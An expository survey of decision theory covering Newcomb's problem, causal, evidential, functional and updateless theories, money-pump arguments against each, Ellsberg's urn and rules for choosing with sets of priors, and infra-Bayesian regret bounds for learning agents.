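Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, and it guarantees a higher minimum payoff. Yet people who take both end up with $979,000 less on average than people who take only the closed box.

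Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given that the agent makes a particular choice. It recommends taking one box here, and would for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory instead uses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as a type of causal probability, which reflects only what the act can bring about. The agent can't affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

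Causal decision theorists usually say that the predictor has offered better options to people who take one box, and that anyone who takes both makes the best of the options they have. But not all of them rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false and defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

Evidential decision theorists do worse in another imaginary case, the smoking lesion. Smoking is harmless, but a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking also causes a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent that treats smoking as evidence of the lesion will refrain, which costs it $1,000 and leaves its chance of cancer unchanged. Some versions of evidential decision theory avoid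 this result, for example by assuming that the agent has already noticed its desire to smoke and would learn nothing more about whether it has the lesion by acting on that desire.

A guarantee of low regret does not help an agent do well against the predictor. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. Regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, so each day the agent takes one box adds $1,000 to its regret. An agent with low regret therefore takes both boxes almost every day and averages about $11,000 a day.

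### Choosing a policy before the prediction

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that even a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box if they could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would still affect what goes into the box. Some decision theorists go further, saying that an agent should always follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even if it made no commitment. This resembles resolute choice, except that the agent need not have considered the policy earlier.

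The difference is clearest when both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million will take both boxes if it follows causal or evidential decision theory, because it has nothing left to learn about the contents. An agent that follows the policy that was best to adopt in advance will take only the box with the million, because agents with that policy usually find the million there.

Demski defends a theory of this kind, updateless decision theory, in a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). According to Demski, the theory is optimal in the sense that it gets the highest expected utility under the agent's prior for the whole problem. This is true by definition. If V(π) is the expected utility of having policy π, then an agent that picks the policy with the highest V has the highest V. Calculating V is difficult because we have to decide what everything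 else in the problem would have done if the agent's policy had been different.

The philosopher MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the agent long ago and put the bomb in the left box only because the simulated agent took the right one. The agent learns all this from a note. MacAskill thinks that the agent should obviously pay the $100, and that on any plausible theory, an agent who is certain of each option's result should choose the option with the best result.

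Before the prediction is made, an agent that always takes the left box has a 10^(−24) probability of dying and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent that always takes the right box pays $100. Always taking the left box is therefore the better policy, unless the agent values its life at more than 10^26 dollars.

But a commenter noticed that MacAskill's story leaves out whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. Consider the policy of taking the left box unless there is a bomb in it:

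- If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it took the left box. The real agent then finds a bomb only if the predictor made an error, so it almost never has to pay.
- If the simulated agent saw a bomb, it took the right box. The real agent then almost always finds a bomb and pays $100.

In the first case, this policy is better than always taking the left box, and the agent who sees the bomb should pay. Demski responds to such cases by saying that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. This is reasonable, but it means that we learn nothing from the claim of optimality until somebody specifies this.

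MacAskill also objects that an agent shouldn't judge its choices by an outdated prior. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that they prefer hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best advance policy is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so choosing a policy in advance agrees with ordinary updating in this case. The two can differ when an agent's result depends on what it would have done if it had seen something else.

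### Paying a dollar for an empty box

In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist misses a million dollars but never loses any money. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which such an agent loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both know that the prediction is right with probability 0.75.

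Whichever box the buyer picks, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so buying it loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends buying nothing. Causal decision theory recommends buying a box:

1. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability 1 − *p*₁, and box 2 with probability 1 − *p*₂.
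2. Since *p*₁ + *p*₂ is at most 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more.
3. The buyer can't change the contents now, so that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

As soon as the buyer has paid, they will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay. But they could have refused both offers and kept their money, whatever was in the boxes.

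The buyer has consistent probabilities and maximizes causal expected utility on both days, yet follows a dominated policy. This happens because on Monday, but not on Tuesday, they treat Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes. Petersen's result about naive choosers excludes chances that depend on later plans in this way. The buyer also violates a principle that *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* attributes to Spencer, which forbids an act that makes an outcome certain if another act would let the agent secure something better.

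Any accuracy above one half is enough for the seller, although a defender of causal decision theory might object that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller is right 51% of the time and puts in $2.02 instead of $3, the buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, while the seller pays out only $0.99 on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, the seller can predict it perfectly.

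The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, which would earn $0.50 on average if the seller couldn't predict the toss. But causal decision theory never requires a coin toss, because the toss never has a higher expected value than the better box. The seller could also empty both boxes on seeing a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a buyer who follows the theory would again pick a box predictably.

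Other defenses change the theory:

- Some causal decision theorists want the agent to choose only "ratifiable" options, which still look best once the agent knows it will choose them. No option here is ratifiable without a coin. If the buyer knows they will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if they know they will decline, both boxes look worth buying.
- The buyer could follow the policy they would have chosen on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee, but it doesn't help when Tuesday's offer is the only decision. It can also make trivial decisions matter. If the advance policy dates from an agent's first decision, then deciding whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor's observation could change what the agent should do in Newcomb's problem.
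- The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each box by the least favorable one. They would then buy nothing here, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A defender of causal decision theory can also accept the loss and argue that an agent's point of view may change over time. In Newcomb's problem, the theory favors committing to one box before the prediction and taking both afterward, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the closed box once the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made the prediction on Sunday. They regard the example as devastating for orthodox causal decision theory. It is at least a strong objection for anyone who wants a theory for predictable agents.

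### A theorem that compares decision theories

People who say that one decision theory outperforms another often don't define performance. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes measuring the performance of a decision theory *d* by E(U(*d*)). This is the average utility that people in a population would get if a policymaker made them all follow *d*, perhaps through education.

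Sjölander makes two assumptions:

- Correct models: the people following each theory have correct estimates of the quantities that it tells them to maximize.
- No direct effect: a decision theory affects people's utility only through the acts they choose.

Under these assumptions, causal decision theory performs at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to choose the same act. This includes evidential decision theory, because people with correct models of the same population all calculate the same averages. But a theory that Sjölander calls personal decision theory performs at least as well as every other theory. People who follow it maximize the utility that an act would give them personally, while Sjölander's version of causal decision theory uses the act's average effect in the population. For example, suppose smoking would give 60% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and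 not smoking would do the reverse. If everyone followed causal decision theory, they would all smoke, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person would choose the act that gives them 1, for an average of 1.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first assumption requires people who follow personal decision theory to know exactly how much utility each act would give them, which is far more than it requires of others. The proof then needs only the fact that the best result available to a person is at least as good as the result of whatever they would have done under another theory. As with Demski's claim, the optimality follows almost directly from the definitions.

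The smoking lesion satisfies the second assumption, but Newcomb's problem may violate it. If people's decision theory shows in their eye movements or brain activity, it can influence the prediction, and therefore their utility, independently of what they choose. Let Δ be the amount by which enforcing causal rather than evidential decision theory would raise the probability that the predictor expects people to take both boxes. Sjölander shows that causal decision theory performs better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 here.

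If the predictor would remain 99% accurate under either policy, Δ is 0.98 and evidential decision theory is ahead by $979,000. Now suppose the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which correlate with people's decision theories. Changing everyone's theory wouldn't change the predictions, so Δ is 0 and causal decision theory is ahead by $1,000. Both predictors could have the same record of accuracy in the existing population, so that record alone doesn't determine which theory performs better.

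### Functional decision theory and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to do well in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is, in effect, evaluating the same function, so the agent takes one box. The lesion doesn't evaluate that function, so the agent smokes. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present the theory and new counterexamples to its rivals, including one where the act they consider best is causally dominated.

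Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory does best in every problem. They claim that functional decision theory appears to be superior in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. A problem would be unfair if a predictor punished people for following a particular theory. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only about which boxes people take, not how they decide.

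The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that their definition of fairness assumes what they need to prove, because functional decision theory does best only if "depends" is read in a way that favors it. If an outcome "depends" on behavior whenever behavior is evidence for it, evidential decision theory will often do better than functional decision theory. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on the contents of the closed box, which the agent can't control.

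The theories also rank differently depending on whether we count outcomes from before the prediction or only from after the agent has seen its effect. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly will threaten an agent only if it would pay. Once threatened, an agent loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. Functional decision theorists would refuse, so they never receive the threat. Schwarz considers a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not perfect, and points out that an agent who does receive the threat is much better off paying.

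Even when we count losses from the beginning, which policy is better depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the blackmailer predicts wrongly 1% of the time, an agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average, and an agent that pays loses $990. Refusing is better only if the error rate is below about 0.1%.

In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make the agent miserable, but its father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the agent might not exist, and it would rather be miserable than not exist. An agent that follows the theory therefore has children and ends up with a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would. A commenter objected that the case requires an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that the father's choice need not match the agent's with certainty.

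MacAskill adds that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's decision function. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might check only nationality. Functional decision theory would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although its supporters wanted a theory that recommends taking one. By Sjölander's measure, taking both is the better advice here, because changing people's decision theory wouldn't change their nationality. But it remains unclear how to distinguish a correlation from a model of the agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what would follow if a function had a different output.

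MacAskill also distinguishes which act is right from which procedure an agent should use, just as checkmate decides who wins at chess but players need rules of thumb about rooks and bishops. The best procedure depends on the world, and in a world where functional decision theorists were burned at the stake, following some other theory would be best. Schwarz similarly suggests that a designer who wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours could give it causal decision theory along with some pride and concern for others. Such an agent would refuse blackmail because it would rather suffer than give in.

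### A losing problem for every theory

No decision theory can do best in every environment. If somebody pays $1,000,000 to every agent that doesn't follow theory X and nothing to those that do, followers of X do worse than everyone else, whatever they choose. The same construction works for any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards people for always picking the alphabetically first option, but that reward is no reason to choose that way in general.

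Excluding rewards for the theory itself doesn't solve the problem. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a choice between a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box is empty if theory X permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows this rule and may take only one box.

| What X permits | Closed box contains | A follower of X gets | Another agent could get |
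|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the closed box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the last row, a follower of X who takes the transparent box does as well as anyone, but following X doesn't guarantee this. If someone adds a special rule to X for this case, Skalse can build a new problem around the amended theory. This construction resembles Leike and Hutter's buddy environment, which rewards whatever one particular policy does next.

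Whoever fills the box only has to work out what X recommends, and nobody predicts the agent or checks which theory it follows. All agents face the same boxes and get the same payoffs for the same acts, so the problem seems to meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, at least if read literally. In a footnote, they mention a similar game in which an agent loses if it acts as a copy of a functional decision theorist would. They suggest comparing how each theory does in the version of the game built around it, but don't know how to construct matching versions in general.

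Skalse discusses the reply that followers of different theories aren't facing the same problem, because they have different beliefs. If followers of X know which theory they follow, they can infer that the closed box is empty if they take it, while other agents can't infer this from their own choice. But requiring the same beliefs for a fair comparison would also exclude Newcomb's problem whenever the agents can predict their own choices. The causal decision theorist would expect the closed box to be empty and the evidential decision theorist would expect it to be full, so the difference in their winnings would no longer count in favor of either theory.

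## Decisions with only partly known probabilities

Newcomb's problem states how often the predictor is right, but in many decisions some or all of the probabilities the agent needs are unknown. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described such a case in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and the agent chooses among tickets that pay $100 for certain colors. We will assume that utility is proportional to money.

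| Ticket pays on | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The probability of black, *b*, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *b*. The agent therefore has a set of priors, and each ticket has a range of expected values. The lowest of these is what the ticket guarantees on average. This guarantee is less strict than the one defined earlier, because it takes the worst case only over the unknown mix of black and yellow. Under the earlier definition, none of the four tickets guarantees anything, because the ball may be the wrong color.

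Many people prefer the red ticket to the black one, and the black-or-yellow ticket to the red-or-yellow one. The first preference requires *b*, the probability of black, to be less than 1/3, and the second requires it to be more than 1/3, so no single prior fits both. In each pair, though, they prefer the ticket whose lowest expected payoff across the possible priors is higher.

Picking a single prior when the probabilities are only partly known can be arbitrary. Suppose a 60-mile drive takes between one and two hours. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the chance of averaging more than 40 miles per hour is 1/2. If every speed from 30 to 60 miles per hour is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* credits Jake Chandler with the argument that no single prior can express suspended judgment about both the duration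 and the speed, whereas a set of priors can.

### Rules for choosing with a set of priors

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For a set *C* of priors, the value of an option *f* is

V(*f*) = min over priors *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

This ranking is complete and transitive but violates independence. In the urn, the black ticket and the yellow ticket each have a lowest average of 0, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between either ticket and a fair coin toss that decides which one it gets. But the toss wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of balls, so the agent prefers the toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome. If the agent can randomize, the minimax theorem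 implies that its choice in any single decision is also best for some prior in the set, so an observer can't detect the violation from one decision.

A more permissive rule allows any option unless another is better under every prior in the set. It allows both the red ticket and the black one. The economist Truman Bewley studied the ranking behind this rule, in which *f* is at least as good as *g* only if it is at least as good under every prior. This ranking is transitive but incomplete. For example, it doesn't rank the black ticket against either $30 or $40, so the agent has a preferential gap.

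Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast Bewley's ranking with its mirror image, in which *f* is at least as good as *g* if its expected utility is at least as high under at least one prior. That ranking is complete but not transitive. It makes $30 at least as good as the black ticket, since there may be no black balls, and the black ticket at least as good as $40, since there may be 60, but $30 is not as good as $40. They also study agents who combine the two tests, as if consulting several advisers who each have a set of priors. If such an agent must rank every pair of options, it accepts a ranking that either way of combining the tests supports. If its preferences must satisfy a weak form of transitivity, it accepts only rankings that both ways support.

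Ellsberg's preferences can produce a sure loss if the agent considers each choice separately. Suppose it faces both choices about the same draw, and pays $1 to get the red ticket instead of the black one and $1 to get black-or-yellow instead of red-or-yellow. Its two tickets pay $100 in total whatever the color, but so would the two it turned down, so it is $2 worse off in every state than if it had kept those. A maxmin agent that considers both choices together sees that the pairs are equivalent and keeps its $2.

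### How consistently people choose

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a portfolio experiment with the same structure as the urn. One of three states had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Each of 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, one for each state, at changing prices.

If someone buys portfolio X when Y costs less, and later buys Y when X costs less, their choices form a cycle that no ranking can explain. Only 20 subjects, or 13%, avoided every inconsistency of this kind, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly. Since exact consistency is a harsh standard, Dembo and colleagues also calculated how much each subject's budgets would have to shrink to remove the violations. A score of 0.9 means that the subject wasted up to 10% of the budget through inconsistent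 choices.

| What the choices must fit | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| The better of two rival models for each subject | 50.0% |
| Any ranking that respects the known probabilities and treats the two unknown states alike | 68.2% |

One of the rival models weighs the worst case against the best case, and the other uses equal probabilities but does not have to average utilities. Each model fitted somewhat over 40% of the subjects better than the other did. In the first model, the best-fitting weight on the worst case was slightly more than the weight on the best case, so the typical subject was only mildly averse to unknown odds and far from a pure maxmin agent.

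Unknown odds don't seem to make people less consistent overall. In a matching experiment that announced all three probabilities, subjects came about as close to having some consistent ranking, and to expected utility, as they did here. The cycles are ambiguous evidence about preferences, because subjects had to choose a portfolio each time, and someone whose preferences don't rank two portfolios might pick one on one occasion and the other on the next.

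### Elga's two bets

An agent with a single prior finds at least one side of any bet acceptable, because if one side has an expected value of *e*, the other has an expected value of −*e*. An agent with a set of priors can decline both sides. This seems reasonable when the evidence is poor. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and argues that a perfectly rational agent would still have an exact probability.

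Suppose the agent's probability for some event H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It learns that it will get two offers in quick succession, and that its opinion about H won't change in the meantime:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Its average ranges from −$5 to $12.50.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Its average ranges from −$7.50 to $10.

Under the permissive rule, an agent that considers each offer separately may refuse both. Accepting both yields $5 whether or not H is true, so refusing both is a dominated policy. An agent with a single prior would not refuse both, because A is worth taking when the probability of H is below 0.6 and B is worth taking when it is above 0.4.

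Elga considers several ways for the agent to avoid the mistake and rejects them all. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but it would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Evidence too vague to justify an exact probability is presumably also too vague to justify an exact price. The agent could also narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing A, and so accept B, but it would then be changing its opinion because of its own choice, without new evidence.

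Planning is a more promising reply. The agent can apply the permissive rule to whole policies:

| Policy | H is true | H is false | Best when the probability of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 | 0.4 or less |
| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 | 0.6 or more |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | never |

Refusing both A and B is worse than accepting both under every prior, so the agent rules it out and must accept B if it has refused A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has already refused A or was never offered it, so rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not the other. Elga also finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

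This is Decision-Tree Separability again. It is as disputable here as it was for the agent with the egg and the album, because Sally has no preference about B that her plan would override. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) also argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a set of priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Elga later conceded that the maxmin rule escapes the argument even without a plan. As Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, explains, a maxmin agent that looks ahead reasons as follows:

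1. If it has accepted A, accepting B makes its total a sure $5, while refusing B leaves a lowest average of −$5. It would accept B.
2. If it has refused A, accepting B has a lowest average of −$7.50. It would refuse B and get nothing.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so it accepts A.

The maxmin agent is guaranteed $5. An agent that plans under the permissive rule also avoids the dominated policy, but it may accept only A and could then lose $10.

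### When new information reverses the choice

Maxmin has its own drawback, which Elga mentions in the same note. A maxmin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, and the agent gets $100 if the ball is yellow, and otherwise gets $100 only if it names the right color, red or black. Before it chooses, somebody will tell it whether the ball is yellow.

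In advance, the agent prefers a policy of naming black, because it is equivalent to holding the black-or-yellow ticket, which guarantees an average of $66.67. Naming red is equivalent to holding the red-or-yellow ticket, which guarantees an average of only $33.33. The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each prior in the usual way, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The agent now names red, because that guarantees an average of $33.33 and naming black guarantees nothing.

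A sophisticated agent foresees that it will name red if it hears the report and black if it doesn't. By its original priors, naming red guarantees it $33.33 and naming black guarantees it $66.67, so it will pay up to $33.33 not to hear the report. But it could hear the report for free and still name black, which would leave it better off by the fee, whatever the color of the ball. Its policy is therefore dominated, like that of the sophisticated chooser in the money pump for independence.

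In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified a condition called rectangularity that removes the conflict. Suppose the agent takes the probabilities of the possible reports from one prior in the set and, for each report, takes the probabilities that follow it from any prior in the set. The set is rectangular if every such combination is also in it. If the set is rectangular, the guarantee calculated in advance equals the one calculated by working backward from each report, so the agent has no reason to change its mind.

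The urn's priors fail this test. If there are no yellow balls, the probability of a "not yellow" report is 1. If there are no black balls, the probability of red after that report is 1. Combining these two probabilities makes red certain, although only 30 of the 90 balls are red. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add this combination and others like it, and the probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1. With this larger set, naming black guarantees nothing even before the report, and the agent prefers to name red both before and after it.

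The agent has become consistent by ignoring what it knew about the number of red balls, and its best guarantee, measured by the original priors, has fallen from $66.67 to $33.33. Rectangularity also depends on which reports the agent expects. If it expected to be told whether the ball is red, the original set of priors would already be rectangular, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3.

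### Rebuilding the set of priors

Even a rectangular set doesn't help an agent that replaces its set as data arrive. In practice, a company might re-estimate demand each month and draw a new range around the latest estimate. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, gives an example with two states, H and L:

1. The agent's probability for H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. It will observe a signal that has probability 0.8 in H and 0.2 in L.
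2. The signal occurs. Updating each prior gives a range from about 0.63 to 0.90.
3. The agent instead builds a new range around its updated central estimate of 0.8, from 0.7 to 0.9.
4. It can take a safe 0.3 or a gamble that pays 1 in H and −1 in L. By the updated range, the gamble guarantees an average of 0.26, so the earlier agent would have chosen the safe option. By the new range, it guarantees 0.4, so the later agent gambles.

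Yanç distinguishes two defects that can cause disagreements like these. The first is the difference between the guarantees from the original set and those from its rectangular version, as in the urn. The second is the difference between the guarantees from the rectangular version, updated in the usual way, and those from the newly built set. All three ways of calculating guarantees agree for every payoff if and only if both defects are zero. If either is positive, at least two of them will give different answers for some choice between a gamble and a safe payment. Making the set rectangular therefore doesn't remove the second defect, and keeping the original set doesn't remove the first.

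The loss from rebuilding has a limit. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and let *D* be the largest difference between the two sets' guarantees for any such payoff. In a single decision, the later agent's choice loses at most 2*D* by the earlier agent's standard. In the example, *D* is about 0.137, so the limit is about 0.274, but the actual loss is only about 0.037.

The conflict is hard to avoid for an agent that wants its range to shrink. Updating adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prior, where the log-odds of *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, the range in the example is 1.69 wide before and after the signal, while the rebuilt range is 1.35 wide. Yanç proves that, if the evidence can be weak enough and varied enough, an agent with a genuine range of priors cannot both always rebuild the range to match the updated one and have it close in on an estimate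 strictly between 0 and 1.

### When only some averages are known

An agent may know the averages of some quantities and nothing else about the probabilities. In a 2012 paper, the economist Ehud Lehrer called such probabilities "partially specified". Agents in his paper judge each option by its worst case over all the priors that fit the known averages. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent knows the average of a quantity that is 1 if the ball is red and 0 otherwise.

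Suppose the agent knows that rain has probability 0.7 and wind has probability 0.6, but not how they are related. The probability of both can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, so a ticket that pays $100 if there is both rain and wind guarantees an average of at least $30. The same bound follows from a package of a $100 ticket on rain, a $100 ticket on wind and a $100 debt. The package yields $100 if both happen, $0 if only one does and −$100 if neither does, so it never yields more than the ticket on both, and its average is known to be 70 + 60 − 100 = $30. With finitely many states, the worst-case value of any option equals the highest average among packages that have a known average and never pay more than the option.

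The agent could instead fill in the missing probabilities and maximize expected utility. Giordano (2026), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, studies how a designer can influence people who do this. They usually pick the most even prior that fits what they know, with evenness usually measured by Shannon entropy. The designer sends them private messages and chooses which averages to disclose about how the messages are generated.

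In one of Giordano's examples, two firms decide whether to expand in a market with room for only one expansion. An analyst always advises both to stay small, but tells them only that they will never both be advised to expand. The firms consider the three remaining combinations of advice equally likely. A firm that hears "stay small" therefore thinks there is an even chance that the other heard "expand", and it follows the advice. Each earns 5, compared with 14/3 in the best equilibrium where they know how the analyst works. If they knew that the analyst always advises both to stay small, each would expect the other to do so and would want to expand.

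The same behavior can also turn out badly. In another example, two divisions of a company want to adopt the same technical standard. They know how often each division receives each recommendation, but not how the two divisions' recommendations are related. The most even prior treats the recommendations as independent, so following them looks optimal. In fact the recommendations always differ, so the divisions never adopt the same standard.

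For a single agent whose payoffs and prior about the state are rational numbers, the designer can guarantee any action that is best under some belief that gives every state a positive probability. The agent remains coherent, but the designer determines which coherent choice it makes. This is partly because the most even prior depends on how the agent lists the possibilities, so the designer can change that prior by splitting one message into several synonyms. Splitting a possibility in this way doesn't change an option's worst-case value if the agent learns nothing about the parts.

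### Infra-Bayesian guarantees

The guarantees for AIXI and similar agents assume that the true environment, or at least a correct prediction of rewards, is among the agent's hypotheses. This is implausible when the environment is more complicated than the agent or contains other agents like it. Infra-Bayesianism, which its nLab entry credits to Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. For instance, a hypothesis about a robot's surroundings might give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of probabilities for what people do.

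Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, formalize the learning problem as follows. (They use "robust" for what *New paper: Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, an online announcement, calls infra-Bayesian.)

1. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. The agent calculates its reward from its action and observation.
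2. In each round, the agent acts, and nature picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action. Nature may take the agent's past behavior into account.
3. Let *V* be the best average reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. Regret over *T* rounds is *TV* minus the agent's expected total reward.

Suppose the only true hypothesis on the agent's list is that the left lever pays at least 0.7 on average and the right one at least 0.4. Then *V* is 0.7, and an agent that earns 0.7 per round has no regret, even if the right lever in fact always pays 1. If the list also includes the hypothesis that the right lever always pays 1, both hypotheses are true, and the agent must earn close to 1 per round to have low regret against both. This target is lower than what the best action in hindsight would earn, but in some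 problems with many steps, regret against the best action grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Appel and Kosoy give general upper and lower bounds on regret, which determine whether its growth can be limited to *T* raised to some fixed power less than 1. Their algorithm predicts observations using a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. A pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which prevents any bettor from profiting indefinitely. Because of the pessimistic bettor, this also limits how far the agent can overestimate its rewards.

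With this method, regret grows roughly like √*T* in two important settings, but the algorithm may need too much computation to be usable. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which a learner achieves √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, with an amount of computation that grows only polynomially. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The possible actions form a ball (all points within some distance of a center), and so do the possible observations.
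- The reward is a linear function of the action and the observation.
- Each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the action to the average observation. For example, the equations might fix the total yield of two crops for each amount of water but leave nature to decide how the total divides between them.
- The solutions of these equations stay clear of merely grazing the edge of the ball of observations. Otherwise a tiny error in the equations could change the guaranteed reward a great deal.

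The learner records which combinations of action and average observation it has evidence for. It chooses the action whose worst case looks best. Observations outside the record count as possible, but the learner gives them a bonus so that they lower the worst case less. It repeats the chosen action, and as long as the average observation fits the record, the reward is nearly as good as the true guarantee. When the average moves too far from the record, the learner expands the record and chooses again, which happens only about log *T* times. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound that grows like *T*^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √*T*. No learner can do better than √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

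Small changes to the conditions make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This happens if the observations form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, or if the actions form a general solid with flat faces. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard.

The wider theory also avoids the reversal in Ellsberg's urn, without making the set of priors rectangular. After the report "not yellow", an infra-Bayesian agent keeps each prior's original weights of 1/3 for red and *b* for black, instead of rescaling them to add up to 1. It then adds an offset of $100 × (2/3 − *b*) for what it would have earned if the ball had been yellow. Naming black is then worth $100*b* + $100(2/3 − *b*) = $66.67 under every prior, while naming red is worth as little as $33.33. The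 agent therefore names black, as it preferred to do in advance, but it gives up separability, because its choice depends on payoffs in a state that it knows did not occur.

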